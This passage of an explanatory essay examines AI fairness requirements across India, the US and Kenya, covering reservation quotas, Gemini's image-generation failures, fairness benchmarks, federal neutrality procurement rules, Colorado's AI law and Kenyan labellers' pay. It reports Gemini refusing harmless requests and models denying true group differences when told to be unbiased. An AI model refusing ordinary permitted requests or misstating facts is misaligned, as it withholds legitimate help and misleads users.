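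An auditor who checks that people with equal scores receive equal treatment would report a fault in this system. If a developer changed it to pass that check, the college would miss its quota, and an Indian official would report that as a fault. The same code could be a legal duty in India and evidence of discrimination in the United States, where the Supreme Court has banned various quotas and the Justice Department now objects to employers adjusting even neutral rules to change the racial balance.

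The contrast has limits. Reservation applies mainly to public jobs, education and elected bodies, so a private employer's hiring tool in India usually has no quota to meet. A quota also guarantees a number of places, not equal selection rates. If 400 people from Scheduled Castes and 800 others had applied to the college, under 5% of the Scheduled Caste applicants would have been selected, compared with about 10% of the others.

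### A survey of what users value

Laws differ between countries, and so do the priorities of people who use AI. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, but not India. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, then chose between two systems 11 times. Each system came with four of the eleven principles from the review by Jobin and colleagues, described in a few short phrases. Participants had to give up some principles to get others, so their choices show priorities better than asking whether privacy or fairness is important, since almost everyone would say yes.

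Overall, privacy mattered most, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency, with sustainability and solidarity last. The differences were modest. The estimates imply that about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity. The figure would be about 60% in Australia and 52% in China.

Chinese participants gave significantly less weight than average to justice and fairness, but they also gave less weight to most of the other principles. Fairness and transparency were still their top two. Their choices were less predictable overall, which may mean that they cared less about the principles or just that they answered less consistently. They were also about ten years younger than the Americans on average, and came from a different online panel.

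How much respondents valued fairness depended more on what the AI was used for than on their country. On the survey's scale, fairness was 0.19 higher for bank loans than for education, where the widest gap between two countries, the United States and China, was 0.13. Fairness was the most valued principle for loans, while avoiding harm gained the most importance for medical treatment.

The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by their choices alone, and these groups explained the choices better than country and use did. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no clear preference except for developers taking responsibility when something goes wrong. Another 32% valued nearly everything moderately, 13% cared most about privacy and 8% about avoiding harm. All four groups appeared in every country, in different proportions. By the published estimates, about 64% of Chinese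 participants belonged to the largest group, compared with 35% of Australians.

### From different priorities to different requirements

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no single approach to AI ethics will suit everyone, and advise developers to adapt to local users. This is reasonable commercial advice, but an engineer can't use it to choose a fairness requirement. The survey's description of justice and fairness combined fair operation, the prevention of bias and a right to appeal, so a respondent who chose it might want equal selection rates, equal error rates or neither.

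Even a more precise survey could show only that people in a place weigh values differently. To conclude that the right requirement there is different, we must also assume that what most people there prefer is right for that place. Marriage shows the problem with this assumption. A 2012 survey cited by Naik and colleagues found that only about 5% of Indian marriages were between castes, so a matchmaking site that ranked partners by caste might please most of its users. But its popularity would not weaken the complaint of the Dalits it ranked at the bottom.

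Requirements can also rightly differ between countries that share the same values. Universalists hold that everyone has the same basic rights, including a right not to suffer for being born into a particular group, and that engineers have to apply these rights to local facts. This means checking for discrimination by race in the United States, and in India checking for discrimination by caste, looking at surnames, and finding out who really uses a phone. Most of the failures that Sambasivan and colleagues describe fit this account well. For example, a lender that leaves out half of the women who want a loan would be wrong in the United States too, so the criticism does not depend on Indians having different values.

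Reservation is harder for universalists to explain. India and the United States both have a long history of excluding people by birth, yet their rules on quotas are nearly opposite, so it is hard to explain the difference as the same right applied to different histories. Universalists must say either that one country is wrong or that equality permits more than one remedy. The second answer is more plausible, but it means that an engineer cannot work out the requirement from the right alone, and someone with the authority to choose for that country has to decide.

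Relativists go further and say that fairness has no meaning apart from the practices of a particular society. Sambasivan and colleagues summarise research on children in seven countries, including India and the United States. Children in all seven came to dislike getting less than another child, but those in the West were more likely to also dislike getting more. Universalists can cite the first finding and relativists the second, but neither finding shows who is right, because both are evidence about children's psychology, not about what is fair.

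Relativism's main difficulty is that it leaves reformers with nothing to appeal to. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, campaigned against caste when it was ordinary practice in his society. If local practice defined fairness, his campaign would have been wrong until that practice changed. Sambasivan and colleagues draw heavily on Ambedkar, and although they criticise Western ideas of fairness, they are not relativists in this sense. They want general approaches that people can adapt to local needs, and accept that some principles are specific to particular places.

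Relativists also have to say whose practices count. Indians disagree about reservation, as Americans do about affirmative action, and a Dalit student and a Brahmin student may disagree more with each other than either does with someone abroad. Grouping people by country is convenient for a company that sells software by national market, but nationality is often a poor guide to what people believe.

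A company that says it follows local values may in practice follow those of the people it finds easiest to consult. Several interviewees described India's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes. One asked, "Then it becomes fairness for who?" BharatGPT's lower ratings for Dalits suggest that hiring local developers or building a local model is not enough to solve this. Deferring to the government also has risks, since officials may be the ones using the system. In 2020, after Delhi police had used facial recognition to help arrest protesters, the official defence was that the software "does not see faith".

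Sambasivan and colleagues want marginalised communities to help identify the problems, say what they expect of a fair system and take part in designing it. Amsterdam's Participation Council shows that their involvement achieves little if the organisation can ignore what they say. Someone also has to choose who speaks for a community, and Dalit women may not want the same things as Dalit men, who are more likely to be online. Still, asking the people at the bottom of the ranking gives a developer some evidence that they share the values in question.

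## Chatbots and image generators: diversity, accuracy and neutrality

Google tried to reduce a familiar bias in an image generator and produced a new kind of error. The company added the generator to its chatbot, Gemini, in February 2024 and stopped it from drawing people three weeks later. By then Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and had apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke".

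### The Gemini images

Image generators learn from captioned pictures and tend to reproduce whatever usually appears with a word. If most photographs captioned "doctor" show white men, a generator may draw a white man nearly every time. Google wanted to keep any single ethnicity from dominating the results and to reflect the diversity of its users worldwide, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*.

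Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*), which accounts for the Vikings. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Neither cause explains why Google released the tool without noticing that it failed on ordinary historical scenes.

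"Show a range of people" is a reasonable requirement for some prompts and a bad one for others:

| Prompt | Effect of showing a range of people |
|---|---|
| **A person walking a dog** | Works well, since almost anyone could be walking a dog |
| **German soldiers in 1943** | Gives a false picture of history |
| **A Black teacher in a classroom** | Ignores what the user asked for |
| **The chief executive of a large company** | Depends on whether the picture should show who usually has the job or who could have it |

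The last prompt is the hardest. Suppose a tenth of chief executives are women, and a generator draws four pictures at a time, each with a one-in-ten chance of showing a woman. The generator is accurate on average, but about two-thirds of users will see the stereotype of four men (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If it always draws two men and two women, nobody gets the stereotype, but the share of women in the pictures is five times their share among chief executives.

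### Why a chatbot is harder to specify than a risk score

Researchers could compare COMPAS's error rates because court records later showed who had been rearrested. No comparable record shows who should appear in a generated picture of a dog walker, so there are no false positives to count. It is also unclear whose treatment to measure, because a picture that satisfies the user may annoy the people it depicts or mislead somebody who later sees it without the prompt.

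If Google had added an exception for historical scenes, it would have needed further exceptions for requests such as a poster for a Viking musical with a modern cast. A general-purpose model receives far more kinds of request than anyone can list in advance.

Researchers usually work around this by having the model choose an answer to a multiple-choice question, with one answer marked as correct. In the tests for caste bias, for example, the correct answer was "unknown". This method makes the model easy to score, but whoever writes the answer key has to decide what fairness means for each question.

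### Difference awareness

Most fairness benchmarks for language models reward a model for treating every group alike. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They argue that ignoring these differences is often wrong. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may require its executive director to be Jewish, although the law bars most American employers from considering religion in hiring.

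The eight benchmarks have 2,000 questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four benchmarks are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or which religious minority has a better claim to asylum. The other four depend on values. In one, the model has to decide which of two false assumptions about people would do more harm, and in another, who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

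Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions the model answers correctly among those where the groups do differ. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model made a distinction where it should not have. If a model correctly identifies 600 of 1,000 real differences and wrongly reports a difference in 200 of the 1,000 questions where there is none, its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600 divided by 800, or 0.75. A model that always says the groups are the same scores zero on difference awareness. A model that identifies every real difference but also reports one in all 1,000 questions where there is none scores 1 on difference awareness and only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

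Wang and colleagues tested ten models from late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Google's small Gemma 2, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Random guessing would score about 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but were no better at recognising real differences.

The researchers also added instructions to be unbiased, like those developers use to improve fairness. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that they were not when instructed to be fair. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness, but the models also made more distinctions where they should not have. Google had much the same problem, because one general instruction cannot specify which situation the model is in.

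The value-based half of the benchmark is more open to dispute than the factual half. One question asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts, and the answer key lists "Black Americans" as correct. Many people would answer "neither" on principle and lose the point. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to pick the benchmarks whose values they share rather than average all eight.

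### Whether people care most about the largest disparities

A developer who finds many differences between groups has to decide which to fix first. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, by Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), tested whether the public thinks the largest should come first. It studied AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions.

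The researchers had GPT-5.4 play invented people of different races, gender identities and political views, 20 from each group, and choose between two ordinary actions. In one scenario, 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed a census form online, while all the other characters did, a disparity of 75 percentage points. The researchers collected 506 scenarios with a statistically significant disparity, but they rewrote scenarios that showed none and tried again, so the collection doesn't measure how common such disparities are. When they reran 306 of the scenarios on two other models, the groups came out in the same order more than 90% of the time.

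They then showed pairs of these 306 cases to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed a review. Participants gave larger disparities higher priority only when the disparities concerned political views, and the correlation was weak (0.26, or about 7% of the variation). For race and gender identity, the correlation was close to zero. Participants gave more weight to what was at stake and to whether every member of a group had behaved identically.

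Many participants also considered whether a difference was believable. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was what a woman would do. In another scenario, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. That case ranked 276th of the 306, and some participants called it plausible.

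A limit on the size of a disparity, like the tolerances in the draft European standard, would therefore point developers to different cases from the ones the participants chose. But the participants' choices would be a poor replacement for such a limit. Participants sometimes excused a stereotype because they believed it, and two participants judging the same pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The sample also had about twice as many liberals as conservatives.

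### Two accounts of where bias comes from

American conservatives mostly worry about what developers add to a model. They say companies train a model on a vast record of human writing and photography, then adjust it to fit progressive views about race and sex without telling the user. Gemini is their best example. President Trump's July 2025 order on AI, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites a model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, popes and America's founders. On this view, changing an output because of race is itself discrimination. The Justice Department made a similar argument about employers in its June 2026 opinion on disparate impact.

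Progressives and civil rights groups worry more about the bias a model absorbs from its training data. The data reflect a society that has long treated groups unequally, and some people write far more of the data than others, so even an unadjusted model is biased. Language models favour Brahmins over Dalits, for example, without anyone having tuned them to do so. In a comment to a federal agency, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) called it a "flawed premise" that the outputs of AI models are inherently neutral and reliable.

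Both accounts describe something that happens, and Gemini is probably an example of both, with Google overcorrecting for a real bias. Research on difference awareness also partly supports each side. Models told to be unbiased denied true facts about groups, as conservatives complain, but they did so because they tended to ignore group differences, an approach progressives have criticised for decades. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to treat the unadjusted output as the default. People who think it is roughly true want a justification for every change, while those who think it is the product of past discrimination want a justification for leaving it alone.

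### The federal neutrality requirement

The July 2025 order turned the first account into a purchasing rule under which federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

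The order also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Even a strong slant that a model picked up from its training data would not break this part of the rule, because it was not intentional, but a company that deliberately corrected the slant might break it.

Vought (2025), the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. His memo repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum they must ask a vendor for:

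- its policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can ask about training, hidden instructions and content filters. It can also request the results of bias tests, such as those that compare a model's answers to pairs of political prompts, and ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include a state anti-discrimination law. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

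The memo sets no measure or limit. A vendor can prove that it handed over a model card, but neither the vendor nor the agency can prove that the model is neutral. Agencies therefore have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a model's behaviour meets the requirement.

Companies and campaigners objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained about the draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations asked the GSA to remove the "unbiased AI principles", which they considered ill-defined.

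The final clause, which took effect in October 2026, mostly removes them. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) reports that the clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, which engineers can at least document. But the government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", using criteria it chooses, and can stop using a model at any time.

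The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. It issued guidance dated the day after the GSA clause took effect, giving its buyers contract templates based on the two principles and reminding them that compliance is mandatory. Harper notes that buyers can adapt the language to each purchase. A company selling the same chatbot to two parts of the government in late 2026 may therefore have to meet differently worded requirements.

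### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, and in April Musk's company xAI sued, arguing partly that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reported. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

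On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a replacement AI law that ends the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the requirement for companies to run risk management programmes, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from January 2027. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. They must also give anyone who gets a bad result a plain explanation within 30 days. That person can then correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". General chatbots fall outside the law if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The state's attorney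 general must write more detailed rules by the same date and scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

Colorado has in effect replaced distributive justice with procedural justice. A lender could reject Black applicants at twice the rate of equally reliable white applicants and still comply with the new law, provided it sent the required notices and reviewed decisions on request. Older anti-discrimination laws would still apply, but the new duties are much easier to test because anyone can check whether a letter arrived within 30 days.

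The federal government kept attacking Colorado's Act after its repeal. In July 2026 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy stating that companies may be deceiving their customers if they distort a model's outputs towards undisclosed ideological aims. It said the Act appeared to coerce companies into doing this, and that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict with it. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* replies that the Act did not expressly require ideological bias, only protection against discrimination.

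Preventing discrimination can make a model less truthful, depending on how the developer does it. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 12% of applicants from one group and 8% from another will default. If the developer changes both figures to 10%, the model gives false estimates, and the FTC's concern is reasonable. But a lender could leave the estimates unchanged and offer smaller first loans to borderline applicants from both groups. Choosing a better target variable can also serve both aims, as it did in the experiments with the US hospital algorithm.

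### Measuring political even-handedness

AI companies have developed their own tests of political neutrality. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The questions on each topic are worded in five ways, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. Another model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

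OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral questions and a moderate amount in answers to charged ones, with the strongest effect from charged liberal questions. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and code, so the share among political responses would be higher. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

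For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against stricter voter identification laws. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful. Three polished paragraphs for one side and a cursory list for the other would count as uneven. Anthropic also records how often a model acknowledges opposing arguments or refuses to answer.

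| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 97% |
| **Grok 4** | 96% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 95% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 94% |
| **GPT-5** | 89% |
| **Llama 4** | 66% |

The grader was Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, although GPT-5 gave the same grades about nine times in ten. The top four scores are too close to rank with confidence, and all these models now have successors. Both companies' tests focus on American politics.

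The two methods can also give different results. A model that answers angry questions from the left and the right with equally angry agreement could do well in a paired test because it treats both sides alike, but OpenAI's grader would lower its score for inflaming the user.

Paired prompts are a kind of evidence Vought's memo mentions, but they fit only one of its two principles. If one prompt asks for proof that human activity is warming the climate and the other for proof that it is not, a truthful model should give a stronger answer to the first. Equal treatment would require it to understate good evidence or overstate weak evidence. The test's designer has to leave such pairs out, and so has to decide which political questions have a factual answer, though the two sides often disagree about that.

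### Approximate neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral. Its developers choose the training data and decide which answers to reward, and those choices favour some views over others. Wording also favours some views, so a model describing a tax on inheritance helps one side if it says "estate tax" and the other if it says "death tax". Presenting both sides requires deciding which views are reasonable enough to include and where the middle is. A model tuned to the centre of American opinion on health care would be well to the right in most of Europe. Refusing to discuss a subject can also favour one side, because some people may benefit from silence about it.

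Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose ways to approximate it. This approach is convincing for the plainest cases. If a model writes a campaign speech for one party's candidate but refuses to write one for the other's, people can see that it is biased without agreeing on what a perfectly neutral model would do. The approach helps less when a model has to choose what to call a tax, because people may disagree about which name is neutral.

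Each way of approximating neutrality has different drawbacks. A model that declines to give political opinions is easy to test, but it may also avoid useful factual questions that sound political. One that sets out several reasonable views is more informative, but its answers are longer and its developer has to choose which views to include. Developers can also disclose a model's leanings. Another option is for people to choose among models with different leanings, though many would probably choose one that agrees with them. Some people also can't choose, since a clerk in a benefits office, or a member of the public who writes to it, has to use whichever model the agency bought.

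## Kenyan data workers: safer models and the people who label harmful text

Chatbots learn from text collected from the internet, some of which is violent, sexual or hateful, and developers have to stop their models from repeating it. Hardly anyone would object to the requirement "produce less harmful text", but to meet it, developers have relied on data workers, who are paid to label, rank or filter the material that AI systems learn from. Some of these workers spend their shifts reading harmful text. From late 2021, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, bought some of this work from an outsourcing firm in Nairobi.

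### How a toxicity filter works

The main part of a toxicity filter is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Workers read passages and label each one as, for example, "hate speech", "violence" or "harmless". The developer trains the classifier on these examples until it can predict the right label for passages it has not seen. The classifier then scores new text, and the developer chooses a cutoff above which text counts as harmful.

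A developer can use the classifier to block a chatbot's harmful answers before the user sees them. The developer can also use it to remove harmful passages from the next model's training data, or to reward a model during training for answers with low harm scores.

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 90 of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones, so it blocks 288 answers, 198 of them harmless. Some of the 198 might be advice for abuse victims or accounts of a massacre. A higher cutoff would block fewer harmless answers but let more harmful ones through. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer usually needs more labelled examples, especially of borderline passages, which someone has to read closely. In one explicit story sent to Kenya for labelling, a character who had clearly not consented to sex later seemed to take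 part willingly. The worker labelling the story asked OpenAI whether to mark it as sexual violence, and no reply appears in the project's documents.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

That example comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who stayed anonymous to protect their livelihoods. OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" business. Three contracts worth about $200,000 covered descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers, split into one team per subject, read passages ranging from 100 words to well over 1,000. Some passages described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

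OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the workers were junior labellers, who earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. Sama disputed much of what the workers told Perrigo:

| | Perrigo's documents and interviews | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages per nine-hour shift** | 150 to 250 | 70 |
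| **Hourly pay after tax** | $1.32 to $1.44 for junior labellers, up to $2 for those who checked their work | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| **Counselling** | Rare and unhelpful; one worker's requests for individual sessions repeatedly refused | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors. It would not tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74.

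A worker with 70 passages per shift has almost eight minutes for each, while one with 250 has about two. If the passages averaged 500 words, reading 250 of them at an ordinary speed would take nearly the whole shift, leaving little time to think about the label or see a counsellor. Both figures could be partly true, because a worker whose official target was 70 might have felt pressed to do far more when commission depended on speed.

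All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit material was limited. The workers' accounts contradict OpenAI's understanding, at least on counselling.

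Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It had started a separate pilot to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and a billing document classified some of the 1,400 images Sama delivered as child sexual abuse. According to Sama, OpenAI added instructions about illegal categories only after the pilot began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Managers told the four workers that Sama was instead reacting to a TIME article about the Facebook moderators it also employed.

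Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid tasks without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. The bonus had made up 29% of a junior labeller's pay before commission. One labeller recalled that when Sama told them it no longer wanted to expose them to such material, they answered that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

### Why a fairness test cannot detect these conditions

Suppose two firms label the same 50,000 passages and agree on every label. One pays $1.40 an hour and expects 250 passages a shift, while the other pays $10, provides counselling and limits reading to two hours a day. Training a classifier in the same way on either set produces the same filter, and the chatbot behind it gives the same answers. Every error rate, impact ratio and bias score is therefore identical, however precise the test.

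Bad working conditions could affect the test results if exhausted workers made more labeling mistakes. But the test would measure only the mistakes, and the developer could fix those without improving the workers' conditions, by paying a second person $1.40 an hour to check each label.

The labellers are also missing from the groups that a fairness test compares, though a structural account of justice would include them. An engineer could write testable requirements for how they are treated, but a tester would need to check payslips, shift records and counselling logs instead of the model's answers.

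### Evidence on labellers' health and pay

Data labelling and content moderation are different jobs, though they are easily confused. Moderators decide whether a post stays on a social network, and those at Sama watched videos of real executions and rapes. The workers on OpenAI's contracts read text to produce training examples. Both jobs can be distressing, but the rate of illness in one group is a poor guide to the rate in the other. Most of the claims in Kenya's courts come from moderators.

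The public evidence on Kenyan labellers is mainly testimony. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job, exchanging sexual messages with people as various characters for an AI sex chatbot. After months of this he had insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and sexual problems that strained his marriage. Because he did both jobs during the same period, we cannot tell from his account how much harm came from labelling alone.

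Perrigo interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers on the project. Workers who were harmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so these interviews don't show that all of them suffered in the same way. Fear of losing work, and the non-disclosure agreements that labellers complain about, may also have kept others silent. To find out how common the harm is, researchers would have to measure workers' symptoms before they start, compare those who read explicit text with colleagues who label something harmless, such as street scenes, and follow both groups after they leave. An outsourcing firm has little reason to allow this unless a client or regulator insists.

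The evidence on pay is stronger because Perrigo saw contracts and payslips, although these documents come from one project that ended in 2022. Koebler reports that many Kenyan labellers still earn only a few dollars a day, but does not describe a sample.

Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to the strictest non-disclosure agreements. After Perrigo's article about Sama's work for Facebook, the moderators involved also voted to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

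### Who is responsible under Kenyan law

In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that more than 180 moderators could sue Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya even though Meta had never formally employed them, Kenyans.co.ke reported. The court did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. The lawyer Mercy Mutemi told the newspaper Nation that if the moderators win, technology companies could become liable for what happens in their contractors' offices. AI companies that outsource labelling would then have reason to worry too. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama in another claim.

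Parliament may close this route. Two months after the appeal ruling, the Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, was defending his Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which deals partly with outsourcing. Supporters and opponents describe the bill differently. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents it as a way to regulate outsourcing firms amid concern about working conditions. *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law* (Wanjiku, 2025) describes it as granting immunity to companies such as Meta and Google. These descriptions are compatible, because a law that makes a contractor liable for workers' claims can also protect the contractor's client.

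Clause 10 would widen the legal definitions of "employee" and "employer" to cover remote workers in outsourcing. The National Assembly's majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, argued that the current law assumes a letter of appointment and a physical workplace (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). Union leaders replied that the clauses on digital work still shield multinational companies and leave outsourced workers' position unclear (Kipruto, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, 2026). In June 2026 the High Court dismissed a petition by 36 digital workers against the bill, because a court cannot strike down a law that Parliament has not yet passed. By then the Senate had approved the bill, and in July it was at its second reading in the National Assembly.

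In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November it told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. This makes the question of liability more pressing, because if only the contractor is liable, workers who win in court may find it has no money left to pay them. A week later The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

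### The international convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists data labelling among the kinds of work the treaty covers. Governments that ratify it must act to prevent work-related illness and ensure that employees receive any minimum wage that applies. For self-employed workers, governments need only consider whether to guarantee a minimum.

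It is unclear whether the treaty would have covered the workers on OpenAI's project. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a platform as a person or company that organises or facilitates work through digital technologies, "using automated decision-making systems". An app that hands out labelling tasks and ranks workers by speed easily fits this definition, but an office where supervisors assign passages to salaried staff may not.

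Workers would also have the right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health". De Stefano (2026), a law professor who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that this right should let online workers refuse to keep looking at harmful content without protection. This reading is reasonable, and a labeller could invoke the right over one unbearable passage. It would be harder to invoke over damage that builds up over months, when no single passage is an imminent danger. The duty to prevent work-related illness suits that case better.

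The treaty requires governments to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, including subcontractors, but does not specify how. Kenya could arguably ratify it and still place most of the responsibility on the outsourcing firm. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot be in force before June 2027.

### Better terms and how to enforce them

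Higher pay would have cost OpenAI little. An extra $1.50 an hour would have roughly doubled a junior labeller's wage and, ignoring taxes, raised the price of an hour's work from $12.50 to $14. That would have added $24,000 to contracts worth $200,000. But extra pay compensates people for harm without preventing it, and a bonus for explicit material makes it harder for poor workers to ask for a different task, because they would lose the bonus.

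Counselling might reduce the harm, but a right to it does little for workers who would miss their targets by using it. The workers Perrigo interviewed said they rarely had sessions because of the pressure to be productive. A better requirement would be an hour a week of paid individual counselling, with the target reduced to match. A tester could check this from attendance and production records, although these would not show whether the counselling helped.

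If a developer limits exposure by halving each person's reading time, it needs twice as many people to label the same number of passages. That is an improvement if the damage grows steeply with time, but could be worse if even a few days of such reading disturbs most people. Developers can also reduce the total amount people read by using an early version of the classifier to label the obvious cases and sending people only the uncertain ones.

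Clients can write all these terms into their contracts. A government that buys chatbots could require the same of its suppliers, as US agencies now demand documents about neutrality. Such rules need inspections because protections can fail without the client knowing. In the OpenAI project, OpenAI believed that protections were in place, while Sama and the workers disagreed about the number of passages in a shift. Labelling software could record that number automatically, and the client could have an outsider compare it with what workers report in private. The contract should also cover what happens when it ends. Continuing the $70 monthly bonus for all three dozen workers over the eight cancelled months would have cost about $20,000.

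### Replacing labellers with AI feedback

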